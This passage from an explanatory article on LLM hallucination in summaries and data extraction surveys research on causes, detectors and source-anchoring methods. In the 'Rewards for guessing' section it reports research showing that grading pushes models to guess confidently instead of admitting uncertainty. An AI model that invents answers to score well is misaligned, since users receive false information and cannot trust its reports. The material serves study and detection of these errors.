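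Contradictions between the passage and the models' stored knowledge made little difference when the models only had to extract the sentence that answered the question. When they had to answer a multiple-choice question from the passage, all six did worse if it contradicted their stored knowledge, although the instructions told them to rely on the passage alone. GPT-5.2, the newest of the six, had the largest drop, scoring about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on passages that agreed with its stored knowledge. Copying a value out of a document is closer to the extraction task, so it is probably less prone to this kind of error than summarising, which requires rephrasing and inference. However, few real documents are as absurd as the test passages.

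Models don't always favour stored knowledge over the passage. In another task, the models had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its stored knowledge, 33.7% when the passage contradicted that knowledge plausibly and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. Repeating a passage also made the models follow it more closely. Both results fit a competition between the passage and stored knowledge better than a fixed preference for stored knowledge.

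Sun and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the text, even as a distraction. Extracting an unusual value may therefore be riskier when the page also gives a familiar one than when the unusual value appears alone.

The conflict is harder to handle when the model has to combine the source with other facts. For instance, a document might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a user might ask which language most people speak in the city around it. To answer "Italian", the model needs the tower's new location from the document and the language of Rome from memory. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) found that models often used only their stored knowledge in problems of this general kind. Simple further training sometimes failed to fix this and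 damaged what the models had already learned.

### Reasoning against priors

A model can have the right information and still follow a more familiar association. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using questions whose facts conflicted with the model's *priors*, meaning what its training makes likely before it takes the details of the question into account.

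In one test, a short biography fitted two similar scientists until one further fact ruled one of them out. The models had to choose between the two, with either just their names or a full profile of each in the prompt. In the other test, the models made everyday choices in which a familiar association suggested the wrong answer. In the paper's example, a car wash is 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk short distances, but the car has to get there too.

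| Model | Scientists, names only | Scientists, profiles supplied | Everyday choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% wrong | 0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 3.4% | 36.4% |

The scientist results in the table come from the lowest reasoning settings. More reasoning cut Claude's names-only error rate to 6.2% and DeepSeek's to 10.6%, but made little difference to GPT-5.2 and Gemini.

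Missing knowledge doesn't explain all the names-only errors. Hu and colleagues asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. At the low setting, Claude answered both questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it then chose the wrong person. The models also didn't simply favour famous names. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of all questions, but in only 45% to 57% of those the models got wrong. If a familiar association caused the errors, it must have been a specific one, such as a link between a person and an award.

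Hu and colleagues explain the errors mathematically. If π is how often an association occurs in the training text, then under their assumptions:

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ π(shortcut) / π(correct)

The symbol ≳ means "at least roughly". A shortcut that is ten times as common in training would make the wrong answer about ten times as likely as the right one. But the formula assumes that, once a prompt has named the two candidates, the rest of the prompt does not change which is more plausible. A source text is supposed to change that, and the low error rates with full profiles show that it usually does. Hu and colleagues accept that stronger evidence in the prompt can overcome a shortcut.

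The errors on everyday choices are more worrying for tasks that work from a source text, because the prompt included the condition that determined the answer. In one question, payroll scans receipts, while a toll agency requires the original for a refund. When asked what to give payroll, a model chose the original, applying the toll agency's requirement to the wrong organisation. Hu and colleagues wrote these questions to induce errors, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary documents. They could not inspect the models or their training data, and they describe their evidence as behavioural.

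### Training examples that add facts

A model may also add facts because its training examples contain added facts. Training adjusts the model's probabilities to match the examples as closely as possible. If 77% of the example summaries contain something that their articles lack, a model that matched them perfectly would add unsupported material to about 77% of its own summaries.

Maynez and colleagues found that their systems added unsupported material about as often as the BBC journalists whose sentences they had learned from. Learning from those sentences could explain both how often the systems added material and why so many of their additions were false. A journalist who adds a politician's first name knows it, but a system can learn that such sentences often include a first name without having learned the name, and then write a wrong one, such as "Nigel Goldsmith".

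The similar rates are suggestive, but every system in that comparison had trained on the same kind of flawed summary. A more direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same articles, with the unsupported facts removed from one set of summaries. Lamba and colleagues list poor training data among the main causes of hallucination, but one of their main examples is cultural bias, such as models that respond to Arabic prompts with ravioli and whisky. This shows that models absorb patterns from their data, but it doesn't show that they learn to add facts to summaries.

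It is also unclear how much this explanation applies to current models, which are trained on far more varied examples than systems built to write one-sentence news summaries. The explanation fits extrinsic errors best. Training examples that add true facts missing from the source text do not obviously explain why a model would swap two prices that are both in it.

### Late in a long summary

A model may also rely less on the source the more it writes. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided summaries into five equal parts. They broke each sentence into small factual claims and had another model score, from 0 to 1, how well the source supported each one.

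For three of the four models, support tended to be lowest at the end, and the decline was steeper in long summaries than in short ones. With Wikipedia articles of about 7,000 tokens, the average support score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.73 in the first fifth of its long summaries to 0.62 in the last. Mistral 7B was the exception, and its score rose from 0.82 to 0.85. In summaries written by people, support dipped in the middle and then recovered, so summarising doesn't inevitably produce a weak ending.

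The length of the source mattered much less. Short summaries declined by similar amounts whether the input had 1,000 tokens or 8,000. These results don't show what happens with much longer inputs, such as the documents of over 50 pages from which some models left out most of the records.

Yang and colleagues looked at *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Llama gave the last sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first and middle sentences, while Mistral spread its attention about equally across all three. Yang and colleagues suggest that Llama increasingly relied on its own text instead of the source. The comparison involves two small models that differ in many other ways, so it shows a correlation at most.

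In one of their further tests, AdaCAD, a method that gives the source more influence during writing, raised Llama's scores in each of the first four fifths but left the last at 0.64. If too little influence from the source were the only problem, the last fifth should have improved too. The scoring may contribute, because it compares each claim with one piece of the source at a time, so a closing sentence that correctly combines several passages could score low.

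### The parts of a model that look things up

Researchers can also test how a model uses a source by disabling parts of it. An *attention head* is a component that assigns its own set of attention weights and passes on information from the tokens it weights most. A model has hundreds or thousands of them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy from the input. They hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked about it. One such sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. Each head then received a score:

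retrieval score = tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copied / all tokens in the hidden sentence

A head "copied" a token if, when the model wrote that token, the head gave its greatest weight to the same token in the hidden sentence. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and Wu and colleagues called these *retrieval heads*.

With all the retrieval heads disabled, the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. With only some of them disabled, it mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. Disabling the same number of other heads did much less damage. This is strong evidence that the models needed the retrieval heads to find the sentence. Disabling the retrieval heads also lowered accuracy by up to 23% in a more realistic test with questions about recent news articles.

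Models made some errors even when every head was working. When a model gave information from the wrong part of the text, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong place. When it invented an answer, they mostly attended to the first token of the input, which carries little information. These patterns show where the process failed, but they don't explain why the heads attended to those places.

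The models in that study are now old, but later work has found similar effects in newer ones. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, in which disabling certain parts of the retrieval heads sharply reduced accuracy on questions about long documents. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that the active heads change from token to token, and that other heads cannot replace the ones active at a given step. A model could therefore copy one field correctly and fail on the next.

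Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used the heads to improve a model. They generated answers with the retrieval heads disabled, then trained the intact model to prefer its normal answers to these. For comparison, they repeated the training with the same number of other heads disabled. The table shows the scores of Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens:

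| Training | Answers with citations | Ranking passages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 13.7 | 27.8 |
| Retrieval heads disabled | 5.3 | 18.2 | 33.5 |
| Other heads disabled | 3.5 | 11.4 | 34.6 |

Targeting retrieval heads in training made a clear difference to citing and ranking passages. Summaries improved just as much when the training targeted other heads, so that gain can't be due to better retrieval by the retrieval heads in particular. The average gain over all tasks was 0.9 points for Qwen3 8B and 2.3 for Llama.

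A model may be able to copy a sentence perfectly and still distort it in a summary because exact copying and paraphrasing seem to depend partly on different components. The retrieval score, which is used to identify attention heads that retrieve information from a text, counts only exact copies, while a summary mostly paraphrases. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) warns that the score can miss heads that retrieve meaning instead of words, and *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) proposes finding them by measuring what a head contributes to the answer instead of where it attends. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) tested heads that carry over whole words as concepts. Disabling them made models much worse at using the right pronouns for the people in a text, while disabling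 random heads had almost no effect.

### Rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models produce false statements because of how developers train and grade them. The paper, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, is mainly about factual questions.

The first concerns *pretraining*, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. They prove that a model that is bad at judging must also make errors when it writes:

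error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

The term δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. In the standard example, no pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model that has not learned a person's birthday cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, and errors in real data would probably make the result worse.

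The second part concerns grading. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 10% chance of being right then earns more on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, where t is a stated level of confidence. A guess with probability p of being right then earns:

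p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. If t is 75%, a model loses three points for an error and should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how scoring affects whether a remedy appears to work. Four leading models answered 4,326 factual questions twice and withheld an answer if the two attempts disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when a point was deducted for each error. The other three models also became less accurate but scored higher with the deduction. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that reduced false answers.

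### Does the argument apply when the answer is in the source?

The argument about birthdays mostly does not apply to these tasks. A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, but it can learn a general rule for finding a date of birth on a page it has never seen. An earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala fits these tasks even less well. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the theory does not include a prompt and defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the kind of text the model trained on. A faithful record of a new web page could count as a hallucination under that definition.

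Kalai and colleagues also discuss errors by models that are poorly suited to a task, which can occur even when the prompt contains all the information needed. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got the answer right by spelling the word out. Losing count of identical tokens while copying is a similar failure, and a model more willing to admit uncertainty might still miscount.

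When a model extracts data from a text, right-or-wrong grading can discourage or encourage invention, depending on the answer key. If a page doesn't state an item's weight and the key contains null, the model gets the point for answering null and nothing for inventing a weight. But grading rewards guessing when the key contains a value that the model cannot find or read. If a scanned invoice has a smudged digit with three equally plausible readings, a guess gets a third of a point on average, while a blank gets none. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that models that can search for information still gain from guessing when a search fails.

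For summaries, the incentive to guess depends on whether graders reward detail more than they penalise unsupported claims. The paper shows that common tests reward guessing, but it doesn't show that this causes errors in summaries or records. Showing that would require training copies of one model on the same source tasks with different scoring rules. A general habit of guessing also can't fully explain why GPT-5.5 nearly always reported missing information when it wrote prose but filled in every required field.

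### Which explanation fits which error?

| Error | Explanations that fit best | Explanation that fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Invented field | Required fields, rewards for complete answers, training examples that add facts | Failed retrieval, if the source has nothing to retrieve |
| Swapped values | Retrieval from the wrong place, a more familiar value nearby | Training examples that add facts |
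| Lost qualification | Incomplete retrieval, rewards for confident answers | Ambiguous matches in repeated text |
| Dropped rows | Ambiguous matches in repeated text, weaker use of the source late in the output | Rewards for complete answers |

When a model invents a value for a field, one cause may explain why it fills in the field and another why it chooses that value. A required field or a reward for completeness pushes the model to give a kettle's weight even when the source text doesn't state one. Stored knowledge about kettles then makes 1.2 kg more likely than 12 kg, so the invented weight looks plausible.

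A model may swap two values because of its stored knowledge or because it takes a value from the wrong place in the source. Altering the source can help to tell which. For example, a page might list a kettle at £34.99, reduced from £49.99, and a model might give £49.99 as the current price. A tester can exchange the two figures and run the model again. If the model gave £49.99 because that is a more familiar price for a kettle, it will still give £49.99, which is now correct. If it took the figure from the wrong place, it will now give £34.99.

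The evidence is weakest on why models drop qualifications, because none of these experiments counted how often words such as "usually" were lost. The answer that mentioned the sandwich but not the park shows that partial retrieval can drop a detail from an otherwise correct statement. A preference for confident answers or a tight word limit would also remove "usually".

A reward for completeness should encourage a model to keep every row of a table, so it doesn't explain why rows get dropped. A tester can look for the cause by shuffling the rows and running the model again. If the model always drops whichever rows come last, the length of the output is probably the problem. If it drops the same near-identical rows wherever they appear, it is probably losing its place among them.

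## How can invented or altered facts be detected?

The experiments on causes mostly used texts with a known right answer, but someone who receives a summary or a JSON record has only the output and its source. Comparing them by hand can take as long as doing the work without a model, so researchers have built automatic checks. Most checks for prose rely on another language model, which also makes mistakes, while an ordinary program can do much of the checking for structured data.

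### Does the source imply the sentence?

One text *entails* another if anyone who accepts the first should also accept the second. Entailment models learn to recognise this from pairs of texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) traces their use on summaries to 2019, with the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. A typical detector works like this:

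1. Software splits the summary into sentences and the source into passages.
2. The model scores each sentence against each passage from 0 to 1. A high score means that the passage probably implies the sentence.
3. The software keeps each sentence's highest score, because one supporting passage is enough.
4. It flags any sentence whose score is below a threshold.

No line on the kettle page implies "The kettle weighs 1.2 kg", so all of that claim's scores should be low. The claim "The kettle costs £49.99" is harder to score correctly because the line "Now £34.99 (was £49.99)" contains the same figure, and the model has to interpret "was" as marking an old price. The method can also flag a correct sentence that combines facts from two passages, since neither passage implies it alone.

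In 2019, researchers found that training on standard entailment examples prepared models poorly for checking summaries. Later detectors learn from examples closer to the task. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) describes how the developers of one such detector, MiniCheck, took claims from real documents and then deleted sentences from those documents, which left some claims without support.

### Vectara's detector

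HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard, is also an entailment model. According to Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*, the open version receives the source (the premise), the summary (the hypothesis) and an instruction to determine whether the hypothesis is true given the premise. It returns one score for the whole summary, so it doesn't show which sentence is unsupported.

In an example from Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, the source passage about the film *Boyhood* names neither the director nor the writer. The summary adds that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor. The first version of HHEM gave this summary a near-perfect score of 0.98, while version 2.1 gave it 0.26. Linklater did direct the film, but he wrote it alone. Both additions count against the summary because the passage supports neither.

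Vectara reports that HHEM checks a 4,096-token text in 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card, while a method that uses GPT-4 to check individual claims can take 35 seconds. But in Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, the open version of HHEM caught at most 38% of the hallucinated RAGTruth summaries at every source length, while the commercial version caught at least 76%. Vectara sells the commercial version, so it has an interest in this comparison. The leaderboard's current rates come from the commercial version, so anyone who tries to reproduce them with the open version is using a much weaker detector.

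### Asking the source and the summary the same question

Another method turns the summary into a quiz. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, cite QAGS, a system from 2020, as an example. Its procedure has three steps:

1. A model writes questions about facts in the summary, such as "How much does the kettle cost?"
2. A model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
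3. Software compares the two answers.

If a question about the price gets the answer £49.99 from the summary but £34.99 from the source, the mismatch suggests an intrinsic error and shows the user what to correct. If the summary gives a weight but the source has no answer to a question about it, that suggests an extrinsic error.

The result depends on the questions. "When is the kettle dispatched?" may get the answer "in 3 to 5 days" from both texts, which would hide the loss of "usually". Questions about the summary can't reveal an omission either. Questions about the source could, but most facts in a long source don't belong in a summary, so many mismatches would be harmless. The model may also answer wrongly from the source, so the software would report a hallucination that isn't there.

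### One claim at a time

A sentence can contain several facts, only one of which is wrong. Claim-based methods therefore have a language model split the text into short claims and check each one against the source. The faulty kettle summary from the first section becomes:

- The kettle holds 1.7 litres.
- The kettle costs £34.99.
- The kettle used to cost £49.99.
- The kettle is dispatched in 3 to 5 days.

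The first three claims are supported, but the last should fail because the page includes the word "usually". The summary's score is the share of claims that are supported, here 75%, and the list shows where the error is.

Splitting text before checking it does not always improve detection. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, tried it with ten detectors, and each detector's average score changed by half a point or less. Their benchmark consists largely of single sentences, which leaves little to split. Splitting can help more when a detector would otherwise give one verdict on a whole summary.

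### A language model as the judge

A general language model can also check a text if the prompt contains the source, the output and a definition of hallucination. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to give a reason and then copy out the shortest unsupported piece of the summary, or write "none". A person can check this kind of verdict quickly because it identifies particular words.

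An LLM judge needs no special training, but its verdicts can change with the prompt or model version. When Vectara tested GPT-4 as a judge with a prompt from an earlier study, it found that *precision* (the share of flags that are right) and *recall* (the share of hallucinations caught) had nearly swapped values since that study. Vectara suspected that OpenAI had updated the model. Vectara was promoting HHEM as the more stable alternative, but the problem affects anyone who compares rates measured months apart.

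### FaithBench and its hard cases

To find out how good these methods are, researchers compare their verdicts with human labels. Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from 75 passages, each summarised by ten models. They kept to passages that had divided detectors, because people gain little from labelling errors that software already finds. Eleven annotators, about half of whom had published research on hallucination, marked suspect words in the 750 summaries and gave each marked span one of three labels:

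- *Questionable* means that it is unclear whether the words are a hallucination, and readers may differ.
- *Benign* means that the words are clearly a hallucination, but common sense, logic or general knowledge supports them and a reader would accept them.
- *Unwanted* means that the words are clearly a hallucination and not benign.

A summary with no marked words counts as *consistent*. The claim that the kettle holds "enough for about seven cups" would probably count as *benign*, and the invented weight would count as *unwanted*.

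Bao and colleagues then tested the detectors, counting questionable or unwanted summaries as hallucinated. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flags and the share of faithful summaries that it passes, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | How it works | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o | Checks separate claims | 62.3% |
| o1-mini, simple prompt | Judges the whole summary | 61.2% |
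| TruLens | Checks sentences or claims | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | Judges the whole summary | 56.2% |
| HHEM-2.1 | Entailment | 55.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Entailment | 52.0% |
| AlignScore-large | Entailment | 52.0% |

Most of the detectors' errors were missed hallucinations. For nine of the 13 detectors, more than 70% of errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had passed as consistent. GPT-4o did better when it checked a summary's claims separately than when it judged the summary as a whole. All four OpenAI models did worse with a longer prompt that told them to reason step by step.

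These scores are for hard cases. Open HHEM and GPT-4o were also at a disadvantage because they were among the five detectors used to choose the passages. On four collections of summaries, including FaithBench, the best method that Tamber and colleagues tested averaged 77% balanced accuracy, which is well above guessing but still leaves many mistakes.

FaithJudge does better. It shows its judge the human labels on other summaries of the same article. Tamber and colleagues tested it on one FaithBench summary at a time, giving the judge the other nine along with their labels, the marked words and the related parts of the source. These examples help if different models make similar mistakes on the same article. With o3-mini-high as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without examples. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations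 and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones.

The test left out the benign and questionable summaries, where FaithJudge was much less reliable. It flagged 34 of the 84 benign ones. Adding more labelled examples to the prompt helped the judge catch more hallucinations but also caused slightly more false alarms. Since a new document has no labelled summaries, a hospital or newsroom can't use the method for everyday checks.

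### Newer detectors

Si and colleagues trained FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter detector, to explain its verdicts. A larger model wrote explanations for existing training examples, and the team discarded examples where that model's verdict was wrong or its explanation unhelpful. They then rewarded FaithLens for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a weaker model to the correct verdict.

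The table shows average macro-F1 scores, as percentages, on 12 collections of claims. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for faithful claims and the F1 for hallucinated ones.

| Detector | Average score | Cost of about 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | Not reported |

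FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to matter. Its more important advantage is that it cost less than a hundredth as much. The scores come from a cleaned version of a benchmark in which 9.1% of examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label, so detectors would probably score lower on unfiltered text. The reward for explanations is also flawed, because an explanation can lead the weaker model to the right verdict just by stating it.

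FaithLens gives a verdict on a claim, but an editor needs to know which words to change. For SHAM-Bench, Huang and Lane pooled 6,461 examples from six collections in which people had marked the exact faulty words. More than half are summaries, and the rest include translations, answers to questions and descriptions of JSON data. Each detector gets an F1 score from 0 to 1 for how well the words it marks match the words that people marked. The scoring is strict, so a detector that marks a ten-word phrase when people marked only two of those words scores just 0.33.

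| Detector | All tasks | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.835 | 0.323 |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | 0.498 | 0.541 | 0.387 |
| The same, with an optimised prompt | 0.497 | 0.575 | 0.422 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 0.482 | 0.695 | 0.307 |
| PsiloQA, trained on synthetic answers | 0.239 | 0.053 | 0.225 |

The two detectors trained on RAGTruth did well on new examples from the same collection and much worse on FaithBench. A detector also tends to flag errors about as often as they occurred in its training data. For example, 96% of the PsiloQA detector's training examples contained a hallucination, and it flagged far too much in collections where hallucinations are rare. Anyone choosing a detector therefore needs to test it on their own kind of document.

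The type of source also affects detection. AlignScore, which was trained on ordinary text, had an F1 of 0.699 for finding faulty sentences in summaries but only 0.290 when the source was JSON. Huang and Lane think this kind of training included no JSON records, so AlignScore flagged correct sentences as unsupported.

Reasoning improved every judge tested. For example, Qwen3-4B's overall score rose from 0.298 to 0.442. Prompting a model to reason is different from training it to reason, which may explain why the FaithBench result for step-by-step prompts seems to conflict with this one. In the FaithBench test, OpenAI's two reasoning models did better than the two others given the same prompt.

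GPT-5-mini at least partly marked 75% of the faulty spans, so many low scores come from disagreement about where an error begins and ends. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of the spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely to mistakes in the human labels. Nobody checked this classification by hand, and both models come from the same company. Most of the other missed errors were subtle, such as a claim slightly broader than its source.

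### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 summaries are faulty, and a detector correctly classifies 80% of the faulty ones and 80% of the good ones. It catches 40 of the 50 faulty summaries. It also flags 190 of the 950 good ones, so only 40 of its 230 flags are correct, or 17%.

If r is the share of summaries that are faulty, and s and f are again the shares of faulty and good summaries that the detector flags, then:

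share of flags that are correct = s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

The same detector's measured performance varies widely between collections. Atasoy and colleagues used two collections of news summaries, QAGS-C, in which 51.9% of the summaries were faulty, and SummEval, in which 18.4% were.

| Share of summaries that are faulty | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 51.9% (QAGS-C) | 81% |
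| 18.4% (SummEval) | 47% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 4% |

FaithJudge's results show the same effect. On FaithBench summaries labelled either unwanted or consistent, 92% of FaithJudge's flags were correct, partly because two-thirds of those summaries were faulty. If it had the same rates of misses and false alarms on 1,000 summaries of which 50 were faulty, only about 24% of its flags would be correct.

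Such a detector can still save work. In the example with 1,000 summaries, a person who reads only the 230 flagged ones will see 80% of the faulty ones. An unflagged summary has a 1.3% chance of being faulty, compared with 5% for all summaries. But most flagged summaries are fine, so deleting or rewriting them all automatically would be a mistake. For half the flags to be correct, the detector would have to pass about 96% of the good summaries while still catching 80% of the faulty ones.

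Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms. If two such detectors made independent errors, both would flag 32 faulty summaries and 38 good ones, so 46% of the summaries flagged by both would be faulty. In practice, detectors often make the same mistakes. Voting doesn't always improve accuracy. On FaithBench, a majority vote among several FaithJudge judges scored 80% to 81%, below the 84.0% of the best judge alone.

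### How reliable are the human labels?

All these calculations treat the human label as correct, but people disagree about hallucinations too. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Before the annotators discussed their decisions, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. After discussion, it reached 0.749 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations, and 0.582 to 0.679 when the borderline labels were included.

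People may also accept a summary that is only mostly right, although by the usual definition one false sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues had five language models score each sentence in four collections where people had given each summary a single label. In two collections, the human labels matched the average sentence score better than the lowest one for all five models. In the other two, they did so for three of the five.

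A reviewer then checked summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. Of the 78 sentences flagged by all five, 61 were unfaithful, so some apparent false alarms are mistakes in the labels.

Atasoy and colleagues found a similar problem when they reviewed disputed labels. When GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the original label, two adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. But the adjudicators, who were two of the paper's authors, read the models' reasons before deciding, which may have swayed them. Even these careful readers agreed with each other in only 83% to 88% of all the disputed cases.

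### Do judges favour their own family?

When a language model judges other models, it may prefer text like its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Better writing can't explain this bias, because the judges were ranking the same answers.

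The preference can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models, and no judge was given its own answers. The judge from each family still gave that family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. This may be partly because judges favour text to which they assign high probability. They gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability of tokens in other answers, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

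Judge models do not always favour their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges did so slightly, but a Qwen judge was harsher on its own family.

None of these studies tested judgements of faithfulness to a source, which depend less on taste than judgements of an answer's overall quality. Tamber and colleagues compared three FaithJudge judges, and none ranked its own responses first. Still, a preference for predictable text could be a particular problem here, because an invented detail is often one to which a model assigns a high probability. A judge from the same family may do the same and fail to flag the detail. Using a judge from another family is an easy precaution, though that judge may still make the same errors.

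### Checking a conversion with a program

A program can check converted data against simple rules, and it gives the same answer every time. The faulty kettle record from the first section shows which errors different rules catch.

The simplest check searches the source for every value in the output. It catches the invented weight of 1.2, the invented link to a manual and the altered name "Quickboil", because none of them appear on the kettle page. But 49.99 does appear there, so the check misses that the record gives the old price as the current one. It also wrongly flags "Usually 3 to 5 days" in the correct record, because the page has two extra words in the middle of that phrase. Searching for each word separately would fix this, but would also accept the wrong "Usually 3 days". The program should match complete numbers, or it would find the weight of 1.2 inside a figure such as 11.25.

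Searching the source for each output value cannot reveal a value missing from the output. To find one, the program can compare the record's field names with the list the user asked for, which shows that the capacity is missing. For a table, it can count the rows, but a duplicate can make up for a missing row in the count, so it can instead compare identifiers such as order numbers.

If the source is also structured, as when JSON becomes YAML, the program can compare the two field by field. It reads each file into a dictionary that links every field's path to its value, and three lines of Python then list all the differences:

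```python
missing = source.keys() - output.keys()
added = output.keys() - source.keys()
changed = {k for k in source.keys() & output.keys() if source[k] != output[k]}
```

With the correct kettle record as the source and the faulty one as the output, `missing` contains the capacity and `changed` contains the other five errors, including the price. `added` is empty because the source already had weight and link fields, both set to null.

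A web page has no such record to compare with, but a developer can write rules for known patterns. One rule might require a discounted item's current price to be lower than its previous price. The faulty record breaks this rule because both prices are 49.99. The rule would not catch a current price of 39.99, which is lower but still wrong.

Reversing the conversion is a stronger test. The program puts the record's values back into the page's wording, for example "Now £[current price] (was £[previous price])", and compares the result with the original. The faulty record produces "Now £49.99 (was £49.99)", which doesn't match. In the round-trip benchmark a model did the reversal, but here a tested program does it, so the mismatch points to an error in the record rather than in the reversal. This check misses the invented weight of 1.2, because the page's wording has no place for a weight.

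| Error in the faulty record | Text search | Field names | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old price given as current | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Invented weight | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| "Usually 3 days" | Caught, but so is the correct value | Missed | Caught |
| Missing capacity | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| "Quickboil" | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Invented link | Caught | Missed | Missed |

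Text search and reversal together catch all six errors, but a reversal takes time to write and works only for pages with the same layout. It is practical for a shop with thousands of similar product pages, but much less so for a folder of unrelated contracts.

Programs are of limited use for checking summaries. A program can list names and numbers that appear in a summary but not in its source, which would have caught "Nigel" Goldsmith. But it would also flag the kettle's "30% off", which is correct, and miss the loss of "usually". Bao and colleagues found that exact matching was little help in tracing FaithBench summaries back to their sources, because modern models rephrase so much. They instead gave their annotators a tool that highlighted source sentences with a similar meaning, and left the decision to the annotators.

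## Which methods keep the output tied to the source?

A model can't mistype a value that it never writes. The most reliable methods therefore leave the copying to ordinary software and use the model only for choices that require some understanding of the text. For the current price of the kettle, the model may write nothing at all, the price itself or something in between:

| Method | What the model writes | What supplies the price |
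|---|---|---|
| Send the data past the model | Nothing, or a comment alongside the data | The shop's database |
| Return a location | `/html/body/p` | A program that reads that part of the page |
| Write a converter | A rule for finding the number after "Now £" | A program that applies the rule |
| Replace a passage | Only the text that changes | The original file, unless the edit changes the price |
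| Fill in a record | `34.99` | The model |

Sending data around the model, as Hoang's flight assistant does, completely prevents copying errors, but the data must already be structured. Converting JSON to YAML doesn't need a model either, because standard software libraries can do it. Web pages, contracts and articles usually need one of the other methods.

### Returning a location

*Dripper* (2025) describes a system that extracts the main content of a web page without rewriting any of it:

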